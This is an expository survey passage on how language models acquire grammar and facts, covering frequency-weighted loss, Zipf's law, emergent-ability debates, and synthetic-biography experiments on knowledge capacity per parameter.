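Training lowers a model's average loss per token, so how much a pattern matters depends on how much learning it reduces that average. The reduction is the share of tokens the pattern helps to predict, multiplied by the number of bits it saves on each of them.

In an invented example, a training text has a trillion tokens, and one token in fifty is a verb whose form depends on its subject. A model that hasn't learned the rule splits its probability evenly between "bark" and "barks", which adds one bit to its loss each time. A minor composer's birthplace appears a hundred times in the same text. A model that hasn't learned the fact gives the right town a probability of about one in a thousand, which adds ten bits each time.

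| Pattern | Share of tokens | Bits saved each time | Bits saved per token | Bits saved over the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | 1 in 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 20 billion |
| One person's birthplace | 1 in 10 billion | 10 | 0.000000001 | 1,000 |

Learning the agreement rule saves 20 million times as many bits overall as learning the fact, although the fact saves more each time it comes up. Many facts together save more than one. If the text gave the birthplaces of a million people a hundred times each, knowing them all would save 0.001 bits per token, a twentieth of the saving from agreement. But a model would have to learn a million separate facts to get that saving.

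Frequency also affects how quickly a model learns something, because each step of gradient descent adjusts the parameters using an average over a batch of text. If each step covers 4 million tokens, as in OLMo, about 80,000 tokens in every step push the parameters towards correct agreement. The composer's birthplace comes up once in 2,500 steps. Only about 15% of the gain from one mention would remain by the next, according to the forgetting curve that Chang, Park and colleagues fitted to OLMo.

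Frequency times bits measures the benefit of learning a pattern but not the difficulty. A birthplace is a single association, while subject-verb agreement requires a model to find the subject, sometimes with other nouns between it and the verb. A common pattern can therefore still take a long time to learn.

### Zipf's law

According to Zipf's law, the frequency of the *k*-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. A related rule, Heaps' law, describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, reports that in novel-length texts this number grows roughly as the 0.8th power of the length, so ten times as much text contains about six times as many different words.

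Neither law is exact. The most common and the rarest words often follow different curves. Words also cluster within texts, so a page that mentions an ibex once will probably mention it again.

Several theories of scaling assume that facts, like words, differ greatly in frequency, with a few appearing very often and very many appearing only a few times each. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail.

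### The Syntax-Knowledge model

Pan and colleagues used this assumption to explain why models learn grammar first, treating a language model as a compressor. Any program that predicts text can also compress it by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token's code is about as long as its loss in bits. The total size of the compressed text is the size of the model plus the length of all the tokens' codes.

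A compressor with little room does best by storing the patterns that shorten the code most. These are the rules of grammar, because they apply in every sentence. With more room, it can add common facts, then rarer ones. Eventually only noise is left to store, such as which of two equivalent phrasings a writer happened to choose.

To turn this into mathematics, Pan and colleagues describe an imaginary process that writes sentences in three steps:

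1. It picks a fact, such as that Alice was born on January 1, 2000.
2. It picks a sentence pattern that suits the fact, such as "[Subject] was born on [Date]" or "[Subject] entered the world on [Date]".
3. It combines the two into a sentence.

The patterns come from a fixed set, but the stock of facts keeps growing. Pan and colleagues model its growth with a standard device called the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. A table stands for a fact, or a small group of related facts, and each customer is a sentence that draws on it. For the *n*-th customer the probabilities are

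$$P(\text{join table } k) = \frac{N_k - \alpha}{n - 1 + \beta}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\beta + \alpha K}{n - 1 + \beta}$$

Here *N_k* customers are already sitting at table *k*, and *K* tables have at least one customer. The constant *α*, between 0 and 1, controls how readily customers open new tables, and *β* matters mainly at the start. Suppose *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0, and the 101st customer finds 20 occupied tables. That customer has a 10% chance of opening a new table, a 29.5% chance of joining a particular table with 30 customers, and a 0.5% chance of joining a particular table with one.

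Because busy tables attract more customers, the frequencies follow a power law in which the *i*-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1/*α*). New tables keep opening, but more and more slowly. After *n* customers there are roughly *n*^*α* tables.

Pan and colleagues then asked how well an ideal learner could predict this text. They proved that its excess loss per sentence, meaning the loss above the unavoidable minimum, is at most of the order of

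$$\frac{C_{\text{knw}}}{N^{1-\alpha}} + \frac{C_{\text{syn}}}{N}$$

*N* is the number of sentences, and the two constants depend on how complicated the facts and the syntax are. The expression leaves out factors that change slowly with *N*.

The syntax term shrinks faster because the set of patterns is fixed. Each pattern adds to the loss mainly while it is unfamiliar, so the total loss from syntax hardly grows as the text gets longer, and the average per sentence falls as 1/*N*. But the learner keeps meeting new facts, about *N*^*α* of them by the *N*-th sentence, so the average loss from facts falls only as *N*^*α*/*N*. In a version with facts alone, Pan and colleagues also proved that the loss can't fall any faster than this, since new text will always contain some facts the learner hasn't met.

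Pan and colleagues compared loss curves from real web text with curves from invented text and estimated that 1/*α* is between 1.35 and 1.5. At 1.5, a thousand times as much text cuts the syntax term by a factor of 1,000 but the knowledge term by only a factor of 10.

### Facts too rare for a small model

The bound above does not limit the model's size. In a second analysis, Pan and colleagues considered an ideal compressor with a fixed number of bits and complete information about how common each fact is. It does best by using each bit where it lowers the average loss most, so common facts get bits first. As predictions about them improve, further bits help less, and it becomes better to use bits on rarer facts. The bits run out at some frequency, and facts rarer than that get none.

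To test this, the researchers invented 400,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They used fifty sentence templates for each attribute and made some people appear far more often than others, following a power law. They then trained models with 3 million to 253 million parameters on 1.45 billion tokens of this text, usually with four passes.

A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned the facts about people who appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the text. Larger models learned about rarer people from the same text. Early in training, the loss fell for common and rare people alike, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the model learning the sentence templates. It then fell first for the most common people. The models they trained on real web text also had a frequency cut-off, which was lower for larger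 models.

Extra passes over the data did not help the small model, which suggests that it lacked capacity rather than exposure to the facts. The comparison between model sizes is less clear, because a larger model may also learn more from each mention of a fact, as the larger OLMo model did. Some of the rarer facts may have required faster learning rather than more capacity.

When every person appeared equally often, however, small models learned almost nothing about anyone, and accuracy on most attributes rose sharply once the model was large enough. The main exception was the city where a person worked. Small models got this right about 7% of the time because they answered New York for everyone, and 7% of the people worked there.

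Several of the theory's assumptions don't hold for real text. The imaginary process generates each sentence independently, whereas real text stays on a topic and repeats related facts close together. The analysis of size also assumes that knowing one fact doesn't help with another, but a real model can often guess one from the other, for example that someone born in Camden, New Jersey, speaks English.

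For grammar, the most doubtful assumption is that the set of sentence patterns is fixed. English also has rare constructions, and the models in the MiniBERTa experiment were still improving on island effects at 30 billion words. The 1/*N* rate probably describes common patterns such as agreement better than rare ones such as "let alone". The analysis of model size leaves out syntax, so it explains why small models lose rare facts but doesn't show that they learn grammar first.

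### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

A loss curve can fall smoothly even if a model learns everything in separate jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that this happens in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model's abilities consist of indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which retrieves a fact or performs a skill. They also assume that a model learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

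Suppose that the *k*-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*s*), and that each one saves the same number of bits when it applies. After a model has learned the first *n*, the excess loss comes from all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{1+s}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{s\,n^{s}}$$

This is a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum all at once. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the model's size, and the excess loss is proportional to that size to the power −*s*. If every quantum needs the same number of examples, the excess loss is proportional to the amount of text to the power −*s*/(1+*s*).

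Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 small puzzles. For each puzzle, a network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd or an even number of ones. A label identified the puzzle, and some puzzles appeared much more often than others. Networks solved more puzzles when they were larger or had more training data, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all of them fell smoothly.

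In Dębowski's toy example, a text with very little structure produces such a curve. Each token gives the result of one flip from an endless list of coin flips, such as that flip number 7 was heads. The higher a flip's number, the less often it appears in the text, following Zipf's law. The text has no grammar, and knowing one flip doesn't help to predict another, yet an ideal predictor's loss falls as a power of the amount of text. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not evidence that a model has learned more than a long list.

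The theory predicts the shape of real curves correctly but not all the numbers. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, the exponent for model size is 0.348. From this, the quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.258 for the amount of text, but the fitted value is 0.366. Doubling the text would therefore cut the part of the excess loss due to limited text by 22%, rather than the predicted 16%. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of error in general and proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. Dębowski points out that measured exponents vary so much between experiments that no theory of this kind is likely to fit them all.

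Evidence that real language models learn in indivisible pieces, or quanta, is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a typical token draws on many quanta, but they acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sudden drops could also be noise.

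The invented facts in Chang, Park and colleagues' experiment became more probable only gradually, so models seem to learn individual facts by degrees too. "Learned" and "not learned" are at best approximate labels for the two ends of that process.

### Sudden abilities and the scores that measure them

If many jumps add up to a smooth average, a test of one ability might still show a jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

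GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of problems that included three-digit addition until it reached 13 billion parameters, and needed 175 billion to add four- and five-digit numbers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues thought this might mean that answering knowledge questions on many subjects requires a model above a certain size.

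Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps result from how answers are scored. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Accuracy on each digit | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong digits |
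|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

When a model's accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 80%, its score on a test that requires every digit to be correct can jump from almost zero to a third.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement. When they added test questions, they found that the smaller models sometimes got a whole answer right, which a short test had missed. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the highest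 probability to the correct option.

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also appeared on tests where the model only had to choose between options. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores remove some of the jumps but not all.

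### Multi-step tasks and copying

Some of the remaining jumps come from luck in the random parameters a model starts with. Most studies train only one model at each size, so they can't separate this luck from the effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

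At many sizes, the models split into one group that could handle the longer numbers and another that largely failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained a single model at each size might see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the starting parameters.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted digit, which has no pass/fail threshold. Strict scoring therefore can't fully explain jumps in arithmetic, though it can still exaggerate them. The models they tested are also far smaller than GPT-3.

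Models also seem to learn copying abruptly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. All the runs with 160 million parameters or more learned to do it, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run.

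In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. The model's attention patterns changed at the same time. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers transferred a few of the new patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, that checkpoint could do most of the task too.

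This is stronger evidence than a jump in score alone, because it identifies a change inside the model that produces the ability. But each task consisted of a single example, and checkpoints that late in Pythia's training are about 2 billion tokens apart, so a change that looks abrupt could still have taken hundreds of steps.

### Grammar

The original dispute had little to do with grammar. None of the tasks that Wei and colleagues discuss in detail tests grammar. Most of those tasks involve models with billions of parameters, but GPT-2's grammar scores had already stopped improving with size at 117 million parameters.

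Jumps in grammatical ability do occur in much smaller models. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on artificial English to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, like the two ways of forming a question from "The boy who is smiling is happy". They then used test sentences to determine which rule each network had learned.

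Networks with three layers averaged about 70% and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100% because they had learned the structural rule, while some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule. A continuous score showed the same split. Averaging over the 80 networks would have hidden this split. Similarly, a model's average over BLiMP's 67 contrasts can rise smoothly while the model settles on one rule at a time.

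Baherwani and colleagues also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which models learned syntax within a short stretch of training. Overall grammar scores could still rise early and fairly steadily if models learn different rules at different times.

### Facts

Wei and colleagues suggested, based on MMLU, that knowledge questions require a minimum model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared MMLU with tests of facts alone. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted each test score against the model's average loss.

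Scores on TriviaQA and a similar Chinese quiz rose smoothly from the start. Scores on MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions and two sets of math word problems stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The models were therefore learning facts well before their exam scores improved.

Part of the delay may come from the multiple-choice format. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, randomised part of the final layers in each, and retrained them on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some copies scored near 0%, worse than guessing, because they didn't produce a valid answer. Others reached 25% or more. Every copy of a model three times the size learned the format from the same mixture.

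The multiple-choice format can't fully explain why improvement on MMLU starts late, because Du and colleagues' models improved smoothly on a reading test with the same format. They think MMLU starts late because its questions are harder. Improvement still started late when theyressed the score as the probability of the correct option, which is continuous. It started earlier on another continuous score, which measures the error in all the options' probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that averaging easy and hard questions together can create an apparent threshold, and MMLU combines 57 subjects.

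The smooth rise on quiz questions is what we would expect from Pan and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy jumped at a particular model size when all their invented people were equally common, but rose gradually when some were much more common than others, because each increase in size let the model learn about slightly rarer people. Quiz questions also range from famous facts to obscure ones, so a model's score can climb steadily for a long time before it learns any of the rarest facts.

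## How many facts fit in a model: the synthetic biographies

Quizzing a model tests particular facts but doesn't measure how many it has stored in total. Nobody knows how many facts web text contains, how often each one appears, or which answers a model could have guessed from other information. Researchers avoid these problems by using biographies of invented people. A computer picks each person's birth date, university and employer at random, so a model can learn them only from text about that person. The researchers then know exactly how much there was to learn and how often each fact appeared in training.

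Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million such people. One of them is Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. As with Pan and colleagues' invented people, a program put each person's six details into sentences. It had 50 templates for each detail and shuffled the order of the sentences, so a model could process a thousand biographies of Anya, no two identical.

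### What it takes to store one person

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among *n* such options takes log₂ *n* bits. The table lists the number of bits for each detail.

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
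| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | the employer's headquarters | 0 |
| **Total** | | **47.59** |

The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

The model also has to learn which names are in use. There are 160 million possible names, so if the text describes a million people, each name adds log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. Together with the other facts in the biographies, that brings the total to 55 million bits.

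To find out how much of this a model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its loss on the names and details. They ignored phrases such as "was born on", which carry no information about the person. In slightly simplified form, their measure is

$$\text{bits stored} \approx N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(47.6 - \ell_{\text{details}})$$

*N* is the number of people in the text and *N₀* is the number of possible names. The two *ℓ* terms are the model's average loss per person, in bits, on the name and on the details. A model gets credit for partial knowledge. If it gives Anya's university a probability of one in four, its loss on the university is 2 bits, so it gets credit for 6.2 of the 8.2 bits.

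### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, most of them close to GPT-2 in design. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Wide, shallow models stored about as much as narrow, deep ones, though single-layer models stored slightly less. When the text contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it. A model therefore needs about 30 million parameters to learn a million people almost perfectly.

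After only 100 exposures to each biography, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could thus store the biographies of about 3.8 million people if the training text mentioned each person 1,000 times, but only about 1.9 million at 100 mentions each.

Changing the model's design made little difference to how much it could store. Llama and Mistral models, which use a different kind of feed-forward layer from GPT-2, also reached about 2 bits per parameter. So did models with no feed-forward layers, although many researchers had thought that models stored facts mainly in those layers. The designs differed only in the tests with 100 exposures, where GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral models and over 1.5 times as much as the models without feed-forward layers.

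Developers sometimes round a model's parameters after training to save memory. These models were trained with 16-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values for each parameter, barely reduced their capacity, but rounding to 4 bits, which leaves 16 values, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Low-quality text can do even more damage. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, each of whom came up less than once on average. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had stored about a twentieth as much information from them as it would have without the junk. More exposures repaired much of the loss, but even after 1,000, the model held less than one trained on clean text held after 100. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

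Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss to a factor of two, and after 300 exposures the loss disappeared. The researchers compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. The models learned to give more weight to the text after the token without being told that it marked useful text.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li think this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This estimate is much less certain than the experiments behind it, because they assumed, without measuring, that the roughly 20.5 billion words in the two sources hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. A real model is also trained on many of those facts far fewer than 1,000 times, and it has to use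 some of its parameters for everything else in its training text.

### Why another experiment found 3.6

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence has 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising them.

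As the researchers added sequences, the number of bits each model had memorised rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. The models averaged about 3.5 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the memory for each parameter increased what it could store by less than 10%.

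This doesn't contradict the figure of 2 bits, because the experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token and test the model on the exact text it memorised, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts about people. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography and trained on it 1,000 times, the models stored slightly fewer facts than with varied wording. The researchers think these models wasted capacity on sentence structure. Memorising which templates a biography uses, and in what order, takes about 43 bits per person, nearly as many as the details themselves. A model that had learned all of this would hold almost twice as many bits as the facts alone.

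Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. Each run had a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.9-million-parameter model would have repeated more than 50,000 times. Both capacity estimates are lower bounds, since a better training method might enable a model to store more.

The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the kind of information. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a two-layer model that had to learn a random number for each pair of numbers stored 2.9 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that learned random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. For facts that a model can use in new sentences, 2 bits per parameter is the more relevant estimate.

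### Real facts, and facts learned perfectly

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies with details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% accuracy. At a fixed number of passes over the facts, capacity rose linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters correctly predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million.

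Capacity rose quickly with more passes at first, then more slowly, and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly learn any set of facts to the required accuracy.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to store all of it. They concluded that developers should give models access to outside sources rather than expect them to memorise everything.

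The estimate extrapolates a fitted line to models about 3,000 times larger than any in the experiments. More passes would lower it, since 100 is well short of the point where capacity levels off. A trillion parameters also no longer seems excessive. The 100 passes are harder to achieve, because ordinary training text mentions many of these facts only a few times, and some not at all.

The models were also inefficient with overlapping facts. Learning both a company's registration number and which company that number belongs to took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. But a company's type and its type code were easier to learn together than separately.

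*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) appears at first to overturn the straight-line relationship. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts without error. They argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. They allowed their own models to process each fact up to 40,000 times and used an automatic search to tune the training settings for each model.

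With *N* facts, the smallest width that worked was roughly

$$d \approx 2.76\,\ln(N + 81) - 10.1$$

Once *N* is large, doubling the number of facts adds only about 2 to the width. For 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward layers needed 4,617 parameters. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of those parameters. A 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be stored outside those layers.

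Each of the 16,640 entities the facts described had its own token, and so its own row of parameters in the embedding table. By the largest experiment, that table held 99% of the model's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, including the embeddings, the results for the six largest datasets were between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

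Another of their tests supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of tokens from over 9,000 to 192, which left far fewer embeddings to store information in. The width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters, that is about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one.

The formula therefore describes how small the rest of the model can be when each thing has its own token. Real models have fixed vocabularies, and most names take several tokens. The experiment also stopped at about 50,000 facts, and the models never had to process or generate sentences.

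Careful tuning did help with overlapping facts. When the facts included symmetric relations, such as being someone's sibling, well-tuned models needed less width than for unrelated facts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only two settings, as was usual in earlier work. Some of the inefficiency Lu and colleagues found may therefore come from training rather than from a limit on what models can do.

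### The plateau before the first fact

Capacity figures describe a model at the end of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model during training, using invented biographies. The model had 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and they tested it on new sentences about people in its training data.

The model went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned what kind of answer each sentence needs and how common each answer is. It could complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of" with a city, but the name didn't help it choose the right one. In the second, its loss on the details stopped falling for hundreds or thousands of steps, and it learned almost nothing about any individual. In the third, it began to connect people with their details, and its accuracy climbed.

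The plateau lasted longer when there were more people. In the researchers' fit, it ended after about 0.43 × *N*^0.81 steps, where *N* is the number of people. That is about 750 steps for 10,000 people and about 4,800 for 100,000.

During the plateau the model was building what the researchers call a recall circuit, a route through the network that brings out a stored fact. For James, it works roughly like this:

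1. An early attention layer gathers the three parts of his name at the last one, "Zhu".
2. The feed-forward layers use the combined name to look up what the model has stored about him.
3. A later attention layer picks out the birthplace and passes it to the position where the model predicts the next token.

Without this route, training can't easily link an error to the word that matters. When the model fails to predict "Shanghai", the correction spreads over all the preceding words, although only the person's name determines the answer.

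To test this, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained new models from scratch using those patterns. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau completely. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than untrained ones, probably because the original model was then attending to the words that show which detail comes next and neglecting the name.

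This is good evidence that the route has to exist before facts can accumulate. It may also help explain why the earliest OLMo checkpoint that Chang, Park and colleagues tested retained new facts so unreliably. But real text contains many kinds of facts, and the model may not learn to recall them all at the same time.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The model could learn the circuit from the people who appeared often and then use it for the rest. But the rare people took longer to learn because they came up less often. When the frequency of the *i*-th most common person was proportional to 1/*i*^*α*, the plateau was shortest with *α* between 0.6 and 0.8. A more uneven distribution lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model was memorising a few people's biographies instead of learning a general method.

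Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by changing the mixture partway through training. They trained the model on a small group of people until it had formed the circuit, then on everyone equally. The model learned more facts this way than with any fixed mixture over the same number of steps.

New people were much harder to add once training had finished. Within a few hundred steps of further training on them, the model lost a large part of the facts it had stored about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably to the stored facts rather than to the circuit that recalls them.

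### When facts compete with web text

In most of these experiments the model had only facts to learn. When Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed biographies with ordinary web pages (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025), the results were much more abrupt.

A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix of biographies of 320,000 invented people and other text, could recall almost nothing about anyone when the biographies made up a quarter of the text or less. Its accuracy began to climb when their share passed about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many people, recalled almost nothing when the share was 30% but reached 80% accuracy when it was 40%.

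Longer training didn't help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the researchers trained the smaller model for 512 billion tokens, until each person had appeared about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing. The details of 320,000 people come to roughly 15 million bits, far fewer than a model of that size could store if it had nothing else to learn.

Gu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Pan and colleagues, that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever saves the most bits. It stores none of the biographies while the web text still offers larger savings. Because all the people appear equally often, their biographies all become worth storing at about the same point.

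This may also explain an apparent conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models tolerated a larger share of junk after enough exposures. That junk consisted of random details that almost never recurred, so storing them helped a model little. Web pages are full of reusable patterns, which compete much more strongly for a model's capacity.

The same reasoning gives a minimum frequency for a fact:

$$f_{\min} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\,1+\alpha}}$$

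*M* is the size of the model, and *α* is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as the model grows. In a mixture where some invented people were much more common than others, the measured exponent relating model size to the rarity of learnable facts was 1.15, against a predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

The theory also suggested that a model could learn more facts if some were removed from its training data. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. When Gu and colleagues removed 44% of them and repeated the others more often, it recalled the details of about 40% of the original group. Keeping slightly more people pushed each one's frequency back below the threshold, and accuracy fell to almost zero again.

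Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model wouldn't gain or lose a whole encyclopedia at once. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to apply to each fact separately.

### Can a different design hold more?

Looped models such as RecursiveGPT reuse their layers to do more computation with the same parameters, so they might also store more facts in those parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. Using four passes through the layers, they matched ordinary models about three times their size on most tests.

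To find out whether this came from storing more, the researchers repeated the biography experiment with small models, some with four loops and some without. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Looping improved the models' ability to combine things they knew. In one task, models worked out nested sums in arithmetic that wraps round at 23, without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary two-layer model got 7.5% right. The same two layers looped six times got 78%, while an ordinary model with 12 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the looped model, got 35%. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that Saunshi and colleagues also found that looping helps more on reasoning tests than on tests of memorised facts.

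In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the missing storage. They gave a looped 12-layer model, with about 200 million parameters, extra banks of numbers to read from at each layer. Looping alone cut loss on mathematics by 22%, but raised accuracy on common-sense questions only from 47.7% to 50.1%. The best version with memory banks reached 51.1%, still below the 52.3% scored by an ordinary model with three times as many layers.

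The gain is small and depended on how the researchers set up the banks. The two other versions scored below the looped model without memory. The questions also tested common sense, which depends only partly on stored facts.

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 experts per layer that used under 9% of its parameters at a time. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter, so developers can add room for facts by adding experts, without adding much computation.

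Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), moves part of a model's storage into a separate table. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how it works. At a few layers, the model takes the last two or three tokens, converts them into an address by a fixed formula, and fetches the numbers stored there. It then doesn't have to rebuild information about a familiar phrase or name from its ordinary parameters each time. Because the address depends only on the text, a computer can fetch the numbers in advance from cheaper, slower memory.

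DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter version of Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. With the same training compute, Engram handled long documents substantially better, but this doesn't measure how many facts its lookup table holds. A larger version has 18.5 billion of its 39.5 billion parameters in the table. Basareh and colleagues' embeddings, also a kind of lookup table, held about 2 bits per parameter, so there is no obvious reason to expect a much higher figure from Engram's table.

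A separate memory might do more to stop a model from forgetting. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a small core model that fetches only the blocks relevant to the current text from a large bank of extra parameters. Training updates a block only when the model is processing related documents. Text about football therefore doesn't change the block for minor composers, so the model is more likely to retain a composer's birthplace until the next mention.

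## Scaling laws measured for facts alone

Researchers who invent biographies can decide how often each fact appears in the training text, but for real facts they have to count the appearances. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google.

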